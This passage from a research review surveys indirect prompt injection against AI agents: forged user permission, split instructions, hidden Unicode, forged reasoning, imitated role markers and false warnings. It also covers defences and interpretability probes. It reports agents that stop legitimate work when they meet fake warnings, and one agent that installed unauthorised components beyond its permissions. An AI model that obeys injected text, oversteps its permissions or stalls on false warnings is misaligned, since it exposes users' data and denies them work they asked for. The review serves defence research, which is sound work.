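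That result is weaker support than it seems, because the emails differ in the clause that the filters had to detect, and a filter trained on false claims of permission might well separate them. The two user requests are better evidence, because replying to the same email can be right under one request and wrong under the other. When the user asked for replies, Llama 3.3 70B sent one in about 97% of cases. When the user asked only for a summary, it still sent one in 49.8% of cases with the neutral clause and 54.0% with the false claim. A version of Llama trained to resist injections did worse, replying in 85.1% and 88.2% of these cases.

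The premise about attackers also has strong support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on the original emails in only 0.67% of cases. When an attacking model could revise its emails over up to 15 rounds in each of three separate attempts, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Most often, it forged an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

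Even without a forged claim, agents can treat permission for one request as permission for another. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for an internal job that the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and for a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. This is the most natural form of a compatible demand, since the agent just works through both items.

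### Permissions enforced outside the model

The model doesn't have to judge the text, because ordinary software can restrict what the agent is able to do. If the user asked only for a summary, a rule that blocks all outgoing mail during that task stops the attack whatever Lena's email claims, and the user still gets the summary. This is consistent with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof, which applies only where an honest case and an attack look identical to the agent. They state that it doesn't show such pairs exist in every deployment, and they consider separating data from instructions justified for simple uses.

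Checking individual tool calls helps when the injected task adds an action. Task Shield, a defence that checks whether each proposed call serves the user's task, cut the success rate of Lee and colleagues' full attack from 32–55% to 4–20%. The check still depends on judging relevance, but it happens before the action and can block it.

Attacks that change a value are harder to stop this way. Progent, which limits tool calls through a policy generated by a language model, lowered the average attack success rate in *Beyond Instruction Override* only from 17.0% to 15.4%. A refund task needs the refund tool, so a rule that only restricts which tools the agent can use still allows the inflated refund. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 tasks that target the same weakness in systems that restrict the type of value that untrusted text can return. If such a system accepts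 only an amount, the attacker supplies a different amount.

CaMeL, a stricter defence, tracks where each value came from and accepts important ones, such as a recipient or a sum, only from trusted fields. It cut the attack success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3% without a defence. The refund case shows that this loss isn't the unavoidable trade-off in the proof. The user named the order record as the source for the amount, and the agent can read that record, so it can distinguish the honest case from the attack. A rule that takes refund amounts only from order records would block the attack and still allow the correct refund. The same is true of the other 89 cases, since the researchers gave each one a visible way to settle the disputed decision. CaMeL's low completion rate shows a practical problem, which is that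 good rules are hard to write for many different tasks.

An agent can often check for forged permission too. If Lena's email quotes a message from the user, the mail system can look for that message in the user's sent folder. The argument still holds when the task depends on a claim that has no such record, such as a colleague's report of something the user said in a corridor. The agent can then ask the user, which makes it less autonomous, or accept that it will sometimes either trust a false report or reject a true one.

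Permissions also fail when the user has unknowingly authorised the attack. In one part of *APEX-Harm*, the user told the agent to run a helper script that the attacker had replaced. These attacks succeeded in more than 80% of runs on average. GPT-6 Astra never followed an instruction planted in a document, but it ran the replaced script, with harmful results, in all 15 cases where the script needed no further information. A rule based on the user's request would allow the script to run, so stopping the harm would require a separate limit on what the script can send or change.

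### Text that gives no order

An attacker may not want the agent to do anything. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings, such as an invented compliance hold, in documents and notes that agents read during legitimate work. The official records still showed that the work could go ahead. The test used 51 tasks, each with and without the warning, and counted the cases where the agent completed the clean task but failed the one with the warning. Xiao ran them with the original prompt and with an added instruction to put caution first:

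| Model | Stopped by the warning, original prompt | Stopped by the warning, caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Each task ran once per condition, so chance failures account for some of the lower figures. They can't explain the jump for Gemini, because it completed 96% of the clean tasks under both prompts. The instruction might make an agent safer against harmful demands, but it also made the agent much easier to stop with a false warning.

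A smaller test told agents about a legal hold they were meant to respect, using either warning language or a plain statement of the facts. On seven document tasks, DeepSeek stopped every time it saw the warning and never when it saw only the facts. The other two models also stopped more often for the warning, but those differences could be due to chance. The pattern didn't hold consistently in a second set of tasks, which involved publishing. The effect of alarming language therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

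Telling agents to check warnings against official records, and labelling how far to trust each source, restored most of the lost task completion. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33% to 73%. Xiao supplied correct trust labels, but a real system would have to produce its own. Forging the labels did little damage in these tasks as long as the official records were intact.

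Ignoring every notice would not make agents safer, because some notices are real. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), five models withdrew from a task in 82.5% of runs when they encountered a notice asking automated agents to stay out. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs after being told it was authorised. False warnings exploit agents' willingness to obey such notices.

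Ordinary text with no attacker behind it may also prompt an agent to act. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes one incident in a university laboratory. The lead researcher forwarded a discussion of a developer tool to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked the agent for its insights. The text was written for human developers and didn't ask anyone to install anything. Within twelve minutes the agent had installed 107 unauthorised components, overwritten a registry of its own skills and tried to run a command as system administrator.

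Cuadros and Maiga suggest the name "ambient persuasion" for such cases, but they don't claim that the article caused the installation. The agent had recommended installing the same tool six hours earlier, and a second agent had told it to stand down. It was under guidelines to ask when uncertain but also to be resourceful before asking, and nothing in the software enforced the earlier refusal. Just before the agent began, the researcher had also written "continué", meaning that it should go on talking, and the agent took this as approval. The article had also been forwarded in the user's own message, so the incident doesn't show how the agent would have treated it in a tool output.

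## Do the kind of document, the position and the timing matter?

The kind of document matters a great deal for some models and injected tasks. Position within a document has smaller and less consistent effects. Payloads placed later in a run have mostly failed because the agent finished before reading them, so these failures are weak evidence that agents become more resistant as they work.

### Kinds of document

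Lena's attacker could put the request for the budget file in a calendar entry or a spreadsheet instead of an email. Ying and colleagues compared 16 such carriers in their test of DeepSeek Harness, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. They built 560 cases that imitated the carrier in plain text and 560 that used a real file, and ran each with a plain payload and 12 reworked versions. This gave 455 runs per carrier in each mode. Their rule-based scorer counted these shares as full successes:

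| Carrier | Text mode | File mode |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Hidden Unicode | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Translation | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Calendar event | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Spreadsheet | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Structured data | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Configuration file | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Code comment | 3.5% | 3.5% |
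| Email headers | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Transaction record | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Log file | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Markdown | 1.8% | 2.9% |

Skills are reusable instructions that an agent loads to learn how to do a job. The agent is supposed to follow them, so the high success rate of injections in skills isn't surprising.

Hidden Unicode payloads, written in characters that people don't see on screen, never worked in text mode but had the highest success rate of any carrier in file mode. Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to how file mode builds and reads the file. Extraction may have made the hidden text readable to the model. They don't report exposure counts for individual carriers, so we can't tell whether the model couldn't read the text-mode payloads or read and ignored them.

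The hidden Unicode carrier alone accounts for file mode's higher overall success rate (6.2%, against 5.1% for text mode). Without it, the rate is 4.9% in file mode and 5.4% in text mode. Chat messages had the largest drop, from 9.5% in text mode to 1.3% in file mode. A real chat file may have made it clearer that someone else wrote the message, or extraction may have removed part of the payload. For most other carriers, the two modes differed by less than four percentage points, which could be noise, especially since every carrier reuses the same 35 injected tasks.

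The ranking may also not hold for harmful actions, because the three text-only tasks account for so many of the full successes. Wording mattered about as much as the carrier. In text mode, plain payloads succeeded 5.5% of the time. Success ranged from 0.2% for payloads that told the agent to ignore its earlier context to 16.6% for payloads that falsely claimed the task was finished.

*Where You Inject Matters* has cleaner evidence, because it places the same payload in different documents and counts only the runs in which the agent read it. GPT-4o followed payloads in web pages and reviews 55% to 64% of the time and payloads in emails 19% to 36% of the time, depending on the group of injected tasks.

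GPT-5.4 followed injected instructions more often when they were in README or to-do files than in code or data files, but this difference came almost entirely from two of the seven injected tasks, reconnaissance and SQL injection. On these two, it complied 59% to 86% of the time when the payload was in a README or to-do file, and 11% to 30% of the time when it was in a code or data file. On the other five, it complied about 2% of the time with payloads in README and to-do files and 3% with those in code and data files.

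README files, to-do files and skills normally contain instructions, which may be why agents follow payloads in them more often. But the most effective kind of document varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to payloads in cloud documents and calendar entries than to those in the web pages and reviews that worked best on GPT-4o. In coding tasks, Gemini opened README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of runs, so a payload there would rarely reach it.

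GPT-5.4 couldn't reliably predict the best place for the payload either. In the tool-use tasks, its first choice worked 42% of the time, compared with 53% for choosing the kind of document that had worked most often before.

### Pasted text, PDFs and images

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, changed the format of a document while keeping its content the same. They inserted a request to remember a harmful rule into 120 short question-and-answer texts, and made a plain-text, PDF and image version of each. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two DeepSeek models and one Qwen model. The agents stored the rule in these shares of trials:

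| Agent | Plain text | PDF | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 99.4% | 67.2% | 54.5% |
| Claude Code | 91.4% | 61.9% | 47.5% |

The agents answered 81% to 95% of the questions correctly in every format, and they usually had to read the document to do so. Unread payloads therefore probably explain little of the difference.

Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the agent's task, while the agent has to open a PDF or image with a tool and is therefore more likely to treat the contents as untrusted. If so, changing the format also changed how the content reached the agent, and the result is consistent with Syed and Yasaei's finding that models comply less when a tool supplies the document. In Ying and colleagues' test, a tool returned the text in both modes, which may be why real files weren't generally less effective there.

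A defence test also supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues reminded the agents not to save rules from external content without the user's confirmation. For payloads about calendar events, the agents then stored at most 6.7% of the rules from PDFs and images, but OpenClaw stored 66.7% of the rules from plain text and Claude Code stored 84.4%.

The format of a tool's output can matter too. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolHazard* that attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free text than when they returned JSON or YAML, which divide data into labelled fields. They suggest that the labels help the model distinguish injected instructions from those it should follow, but didn't test this.

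### Position within a document

Huang and colleagues also varied the payload's position in the document. OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.3% of trials with the payload at the top, 66.7% with it in the middle and 59.6% with it at the bottom. For Claude Code the rates were 87.8%, 83.0% and 86.7%, so only OpenClaw showed a clear advantage for the top. Each document was only a question with its answer options, so the top and bottom were a few lines apart and the test can't show what happens in a long report.

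How the payload referred to the user and the agent affected Claude Code more than OpenClaw. Claude Code stored the rule in 83.0% of trials when the payload was in the first person, as if the user had written it, compared with 54.4% when it addressed the agent directly and 48.1% when it used impersonal language. OpenClaw's rates for the three versions were between 65.2% and 67.4%.

The Claude Code result fits the idea that agents comply more when a request seems to come from the user. However, the first-person version asked for help making a note, while the other two mentioned long-term memory, so grammatical person may not be the cause.

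*Where You Inject Matters* compared three positions in a wider range of documents, again counting only the runs in which the agent read the payload:

| Tasks | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

The end had the highest rate in all three, though the differences in coding are negligible. Mou and colleagues similarly found that payloads in the last field of a tool response worked better than those in earlier fields. Text at the end may have more influence because it is closest to where the model writes its next action. For OpenClaw, however, the end was the worst position.

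### The step of the run

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* moved the payload from the first tool output to each of the next four, in 20 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate fell from 60% to zero. Splitting the rate into exposure and compliance shows how much of the fall came from agents not reaching the payload. The last column gives the rate we would expect if agents that reached the payload always complied two thirds of the time, as they did at the first output:

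| Tool output with the payload | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | ASR | ASR expected from exposure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% | 23% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% | 23% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 13% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 3% |

Lower exposure accounts for about 47 of the 60 points lost by the fourth output, just as it accounts for most of the drop between the first two. Every scenario needed at most three tools, so an agent reached the fourth or fifth output only by making extra calls. The two zeros are based on five runs in total.

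Compliance among exposed runs also fell, from 67% at the first output to 29% at the third. The paper suggests that earlier harmless outputs establish a context in which a late instruction looks irrelevant. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. Exposed runs complied in 12 of 18 cases at the first output and 6 of 14 at the second and third combined, a difference with p ≈ 0.28 by Fisher's exact test. Moving the payload later also put it in a different tool's output, for example a contact list instead of a calendar, so the kind of document changed along with the timing.

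The exposure figures are also imperfect. They come from counting tool calls, and a software fault kept the payload from being delivered in five combinations of scenario and position. The paper counts the runs in those combinations as not having reached the payload.

The paper recommends cleaning at least the first tool output, because 67% of the successful attacks occurred there. That share depends on testing each position equally often, whereas an attacker would choose the position that works best. In the four file-theft scenarios, the payload worked twice in the first output and three times in the second, because the agent often had to find a file before opening it. For such tasks, the paper recommends cleaning the second output too.

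Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't comply at the later positions either, but it made at most one tool call in 102 of its 120 runs (including 20 without an attack), so it rarely reached a payload there.

The depth study also varied the maximum number of turns. With limits of three, five and seven turns, GPT-4o-mini followed the payload in the first output in 60%, 60% and 65% of runs. The rates for payloads in the second and third outputs were 20% and 10% under every limit. Agents usually finished before the limit could affect them. With seven turns, only four of 20 runs reached the fourth output and none reached the fifth. A turn limit could matter in longer tasks, which the study didn't test.

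Mou and colleagues used tasks averaging 15.56 steps and found that payloads succeeded more often at the earliest point where the agent could read them than at later points. They placed payloads only in content that agents had read in runs without an attack. However, their success rates cover all attacked runs, including any in which the agent never reached the payload, so some of this difference too could arise because agents read later payloads less often.

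*Where You Inject Matters* avoids this problem by counting only payloads that the agent read. Across 1,440 trials, it tested all 24 orders in which an agent could read four workplace applications, and the attack success rate varied little with how late the payload appeared. This suggests that timing itself has little effect. But GPT-5.4 followed only about 2% to 6% of payloads in these tasks, so a real effect would be hard to detect.

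### Instructions split across several places

Lena's attacker could name the budget file in one email and the outside address in another, so that the agent would have to combine them to get the whole request. Split instructions rarely work if the attacker can't revise them. In Ying and colleagues' test, they succeeded in 2.1% of text-mode runs and 4.6% of file-mode runs, compared with 5.5% and 5.9% for plain payloads. *Divide and Inject* reports a similar success rate, 5.1% across seven models, for fixed fragments spread through a long text.

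Agents combined fragments of an injected instruction much more often when the attacker could learn from failures. The researchers split each instruction into two fragments, put them in about 8,000 tokens of filler, and added a cue telling the agent to combine them. After each round of attempts, a language model rewrote the fragments and the cue. This search found a working attack for 61.4% of the pairs of user task and injected task, compared with 32.8% for a similar search that kept the instruction whole and used no filler.

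Each search ran the agent up to 129 times and stopped at the first success. These percentages therefore measure how often a search found any working attack, and a single split instruction probably succeeds much less often.

The filler was essential. The researchers tested it on the four models where splitting had helped most:

| Instruction | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 29.3% | 25.3% |
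| Split | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Agents that can combine fragments across thousands of tokens should also be able to combine them in a short text, so a failure to understand the instruction probably doesn't explain the zero. They may have found the fragments more suspicious without the filler, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The researchers also removed fragments from attacks that had worked. These attacks never succeeded with the cue alone, but with the cue and one fragment they succeeded up to 29.3% of the time, depending on the model and the environment. Some fragments therefore contained enough information for the agent to guess the rest.

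When the fragments were in separate tool outputs, the search succeeded for 40.7% of the pairs with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. With the longer filler, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 96.3% for Ministral 3 14B. The rate for Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 72.8% when both fragments were in the same text to 3.7% when they were in separate outputs. The attacks with separate outputs also repeated each fragment three times and encouraged the agent to remember related information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the fragments. A filter that checks each tool output on its own could miss such an attack, because no single output has to contain the full instruction.

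## How does a model decide whether text is data or an instruction?

A model can judge where a piece of text came from by the role marker that the software puts in front of it and by how the text reads. For most of Lena's email, both indicate that the text came from a tool. The request to forward the budget file has the same tool marker, but it reads like something a user would type.

Developers train models to give text marked as tool output less authority than the user's messages. When an agent still obeys a request in a tool output to send a file, its behaviour doesn't show why. The model may have mistaken the request for the user's, or it may have recognised it as tool text and followed it regardless. A refusal is ambiguous too, because the model may only have recognised a familiar kind of attack and might still follow an unfamiliar one. Researchers have examined what happens inside models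 to tell these cases apart.

### Reading a role from activations

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these numbers. It weights each number, adds up the results for each possible answer and turns the totals into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

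Here h is the activation, r is one of the possible roles, and the w's and b's are the probe's learned parameters. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the role, but not that the model uses it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes of this kind on ordinary web text in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They made five copies of each passage and marked them as system text, user text, tool text, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. The words were identical, so the probes could only learn how the markers affect the activations. The researchers call the probability that a token is user text its "Userness", and the probability that it is tool text its "Toolness".

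They then applied the probes to messages from 200 real conversations, first with the correct user markers and then with the whole conversation inside tool markers:

| Model | Userness, user markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

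Userness dropped by only 3 to 12 points under tool markers, whereas it would have dropped to about zero if the marker alone determined the role. Ye and colleagues explain this result as role confusion, in which a model represents text that sounds like a certain role much as it represents text with that role's marker, and the text gains the role's authority.

They also conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal representation, but the probes don't establish that. The probes show that phrasing moves activations in the same direction as the marker does, and further. Information about the real marker could still be present in some other direction, and a probe trained on conversations that vary phrasing and marker independently might find it. Behaviour also suggests that the marker has some effect, since Syed and Yasaei's models complied less often when a tool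 supplied the document.

Position is another cue. On GPT-OSS 20B, unlabelled text at the start of the input registered as almost 100% system text, while a system message placed 100 tokens in registered as about 5%. This may help explain why models sometimes put a user's instruction above the developer's. In 160 prompts where the two conflicted, the balance between system and user readings predicted which instruction would win with an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone reached 0.59.

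### Forged reasoning

Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer, and they are supposed to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this by imitating that reasoning. Their agent had access to a command line and a file of secrets, and the user asked it to summarise a web page. Each of 100 pages had two versions. One hid a command, written as if by the user, to send the file to an outside server. The other added a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that sending the file was allowed.

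The plain command worked on 0% to 2% of pages, except on GPT-OSS 20B, where it worked on 26%. With the forged reasoning, success rates were 56% to 70% on every model tested. The probes gave the forged paragraph an average 84% probability of being the model's own reasoning and 11% of being tool text.

The forged paragraph also gives a reason to comply, which can itself raise compliance. To separate style from argument, the researchers used a different setting, where the user's message contained one of 313 harmful requests followed by forged reasoning. Style mattered far more than whether the argument made sense. When another model rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the average attack success rate across six models fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against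 63%).

Partial rewrites show which features of the style carried the effect:

| What the rewrite changed | Probability of being the model's reasoning | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| The pronouns "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| The single most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| The five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary sentences | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

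The typical phrase was "The user", and replacing it lowered attack success by 19 points. The paper presents these figures as results for GPT-OSS 20B, but elsewhere it reports over 80% success on that model and 61% as the average across six models, so it is unclear which models the last column covers. Across the rows, attack success still falls as the probe's reading falls.

These rewrites were all in user messages. The paper doesn't report a test that removed the style from forged reasoning in a tool output, so how much style matters there is unknown. In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues add that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning, rather than to recognise where text comes from.

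### Imitated role markers

An attacker can also state a role outright, for example by labeling the injected request as the user's. The attacker usually can't insert the real marker because, as Ye and colleagues explain, the provider's software splits any typed marker into several ordinary tokens instead of encoding it as one special token. An imitation might still work if models respond to what a label looks like.

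Their test of this is the most relevant here because the payload was in a tool output and the command never changed. They wrote 212 frames for a command to send out a secrets file. Of these, 73 stated in plain words who was speaking, 42 copied the markers of 14 other models, 67 were small variations on such markers, and 30 gave no sign of a role. They put each framed command in a web page and ran 1,000 attacks on GPT-OSS 20B.

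Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by Userness. The frames with the lowest Userness mostly presented the command as a tool call or a tool result. Attack success rose from 2% in the lowest-Userness group of attempts to 70% in the highest. The probe was applied to the command before the model had written any response, so it wasn't just detecting a decision already stated in the output.

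A logistic regression separates the effect of Userness from that of the stated role. With the stated role held fixed, an increase of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601). With Userness held fixed, frames that named the user had about 4.4 times the odds of frames that named a tool (e^1.48). The stated role therefore had an effect that the probe didn't capture. Either Userness imperfectly measures how the model represents the role, or a label also works in some other way, for instance by making the command stand out from the page.

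Imitated role markers seem to raise compliance in some models. In Lee, Kim and Lee's tests, imitation conversation turns worked far more often than a plain directive. However, GPT-OSS 20B was the model most open to plain commands in the forged-reasoning experiment, and the effect may be much smaller on other models. Role confusion would also explain why the GPT models in the memory study stored a false memory when the request looked like the user's own.

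### A mock tool call as protection

If models gave tool text the least authority, developers could protect a prompt by moving untrusted text into a tool output. A small workshop study tried this with judge models, which grade other models' answers. An attacking model wrote a fake answer meant to win a good grade and revised it over seven rounds. Depending on the condition, the judge saw the answer either in the user's message or as the output of a mock tool it had supposedly called. The study covered seven judge models and three grading tasks, with 18 attack searches per condition.

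The mock tool gave no general protection. On school mathematics problems, it made attacks more successful on most of the models. The differences between setups were especially large for GPT-5.4, which the upper-quartile attack fooled on 97% of questions with the mock tool and on 86% when the prompt also warned that the answer might be manipulative. When the answer was in the user's message and a warning was in the system message, the attack never fooled it. On the other two tasks, the effects were smaller and no model reliably benefited.

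The successful attacks typically repeated the desired verdict and included a claim that the answer had already been verified. The researchers speculate that models learn in training to treat tool results as true, because search results and program outputs usually are. A tool marker might then make a model less likely to follow an instruction but more likely to accept a claim. That would reconcile this result with Syed and Yasaei's, where the payload was an instruction to act.

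The two differ in other ways, though. The attacker optimised its text separately for each condition, so the payloads weren't matched. Most of the judges also answered without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched on, the success rate with the mock tool fell to 27%, and the mock tool no longer did worse than the alternatives.

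### Copying activations between runs

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect. Activation patching tests this more directly. The experimenter runs a model on two prompts, copies the activation at one layer and token from the first run (the donor) into the second (the recipient), and lets the second run finish. If the recipient's output changes, the copied activation contained something that affects the output.

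*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) combined probes with patching on small open models from 2024. It uses "role" differently from Ye and colleagues, to mean whether the user has authorised a command or only supplied it as data. In one pair of prompts, the user asks the model either to carry out a calculation or to summarise a note containing the same calculation.

The experiment used 1,440 prompts for each of two models, combining 60 pieces of content with six styles of paraphrase, both roles (data and instruction), and versions with and without quotation marks. In the strictest test, the format paired with instructions in the training set was paired with data in the test set, so a probe that relied on quotation marks would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only surface features, such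 as length, punctuation and position, scored 0.508.

Format therefore doesn't explain the result, but the meaning of the request might. The probe read the last token before the model's response, and by then the model may already represent whether it is about to calculate or summarise. Both versions of the command were in the user's message, so the test provides little evidence about recognising text from a tool.

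For the patching test, they used 100 pairs of prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation. The model had to name the right tool. They first copied the donor's whole activation at the last token. They then split the activation into two parts, using the direction d that runs from the average activation for data to the average for instructions, scaled to length one. Copying only the part along this direction gives

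h′ = h + [d · (hᴰ − h)] d

where h is the recipient's activation and hᴰ is the donor's. With invented activations of just two numbers, suppose that the recipient's is (1, 4), the donor's is (5, 7) and d is (1, 0). The role-only patch gives (5, 4), and copying everything else gives (1, 7).

These are the shares of pairs in which the model switched to the donor's tool:

| Layer (of 28) | Whole activation | Role part only | Everything else |
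|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

In a less strict test on the same model, a probe could identify the role perfectly at layer 4. Changing the role affected the model's choice of tool only at much later layers.

The role part accounts for most of the effect, which is odd because the weather request and the calculation are both instructions from the user and differ in the tool they need. The role direction may partly encode what the model is about to do, which would also fit the worry about the probes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs don't isolate role.

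### Edits during attacks

Yu and colleagues then studied attacks in AgentDojo using matched pairs of runs, one where the attack had worked and one where the agent had resisted. Copying the activation at layer 20 from the hijacked run into the resisting run raised the attack success rate in the resisting runs to 65.4%, compared with about 6% for random replacements. The reverse swap lowered the rate in the hijacked runs to 15.2%. A whole activation carries everything that differs between two runs, so the swap doesn't identify which difference changed the agent's behavior.

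They therefore tried editing a single direction, without a donor:

h′ = h − λ · max(0, d · h − μ) · d

The edit changes an activation only when it lies further along d than μ, the average for harmless prompts. The edit then pushes the activation back along d, with a strength set by λ. In the large AgentDojo test, λ was 32, so an activation that was 1 above μ ended up 31 below it instead of returning to the average.

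An edit using the role direction from the first experiment had almost no effect. Of 240 attacks in the Slack environment, 33.8% succeeded with the edit and 34.6% without it. An edit using a direction taken from the difference between hijacked and resisted runs in the same environment lowered the success rate to 21.2%. The corresponding edit in the workspace environment lowered it from 31.2% to 18.8%, and the completion of ordinary tasks changed by less than two points.

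The edit failed even though the role direction predicted the outcome of attacks. At layer 20, where the researchers made the edit, the direction separated hijacked from resisted runs with an AUROC of 0.727. A signal can therefore predict whether an agent will comply without being a useful target for intervention.

The edit also had to be in the right place. With directions learned from attack runs, the researchers edited different tokens in 96 runs on each of two models. These are the resulting attack success rates:

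| Where the edit was | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the agent's next action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| The payload itself | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| A random token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The choice of layer to edit mattered more in longer runs. On Qwen, moving the edit from layer 20 to layer 24 raised attack success from 38.6% to 84.1% in runs of three or more steps, but only from 22.5% to 25.0% in one-step runs. Editing every token of the tool output at layer 24 brought the overall rate back down to 32.3%. A payload stays in the input at every later step, so it can probably influence the model again after an edit at a single token.

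Finally, the edits transferred poorly to other kinds of attack. A direction learned from synthetic tool outputs cut attack success from 85.2% to 15.4% on similar attacks, but hardly affected attacks in Slack or through stored memories. Directions learned in those two settings lowered success there, from 33.3% to 21.8% in Slack and from 62.4% to 18.5% for memories. The edit also cut success from 85.1% to 8.5% for direct payloads, but only from 45.2% to 39.1% for payloads encoded in Base64.

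Slack messages in AgentDojo also reach the agent as tool outputs, so the failure to transfer from synthetic tool outputs to Slack must come from differences in the text, the tasks or the length of the runs, not from the role marker. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as poor transfer between channels. The probe's ability to read the role was much less sensitive to the setting. Its AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958 after the researchers removed the part of the activations that identified the channel.

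### Poisoned tool descriptions

Syed and Yasaei also used probes and patching, but only on their 50 tool-description cases. Their probes distinguished malicious text from harmless text of the same length. Within a single channel, accuracy was 87% to 99% on Llama 3.3 70B and 94% to 100% on GPT-OSS 120B.

The probes failed on channels they weren't trained on, so they hadn't learned a general sign of malicious content. At layer 64 of 80 in Llama, a probe trained on user messages was right 50% of the time on tool descriptions, no better than guessing, and one trained on tool descriptions was right 55% of the time on user messages. GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern.

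For patching, they copied the last token's activation from the malicious prompt into the harmless one, and then did the reverse. They measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved towards the donor's:

Δ = cos(patched, donor) − cos(patched, recipient)

Here cos measures how similar two sets of probabilities are. At layers 48 and 64 of Llama, the average was about +0.09 in both directions. Patches at layer 32 had no clear effect, and patches at layer 16 moved the output slightly the wrong way.

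In 44 of the 50 cases, the malicious and harmless prompts led to the same first token, so a patch had little to change. In the other six, copying the malicious activation switched the first token in five, and copying the harmless one switched it in all six. These few cases could account for nearly all of the average shift, since six shifts of 0.75 and 44 of zero would also average 0.09. A first token also isn't a tool call, so these switches don't show that the model would have carried out the attack.

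Syed and Yasaei conclude that the activations contain the relevant signal, but in a form too complex for a linear probe to detect. That is hard to reconcile with probes that were at least 87% accurate within each channel. A simpler explanation is that the signal takes a different form in each channel. The patching results on GPT-OSS 120B don't distinguish between these explanations. The patching effect grew steadily with depth and reached 100% at the last layer, but a perfect score is guaranteed there because the copied activation fully determines the next token.

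### Recognising and obeying

Despite these weaknesses, both papers suggest that a model can recognise what a text is without using that information to decide whether to obey it. Probes on GPT-OSS 120B distinguished malicious descriptions from harmless ones almost perfectly, yet the model complied in 47.3% of its trials with payloads in tool text. In the Qwen tests, the role was readable at depths where changing it had no effect, and editing the role direction barely reduced attacks in Slack.

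This complicates Ye and colleagues' account, in which injections succeed because the model misidentifies the speaker. Misidentification may well explain why a label that names the user works so well on GPT-OSS 20B. But a model could also represent the source of a request correctly and comply anyway, and a correlation between Userness and success can't rule that out. A direct test would keep the same payload in a tool output, edit only the activations along the Userness direction, and measure whether the agent stops complying. None of the three papers reports this experiment.

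## Does the Model Context Protocol change how often injections succeed?

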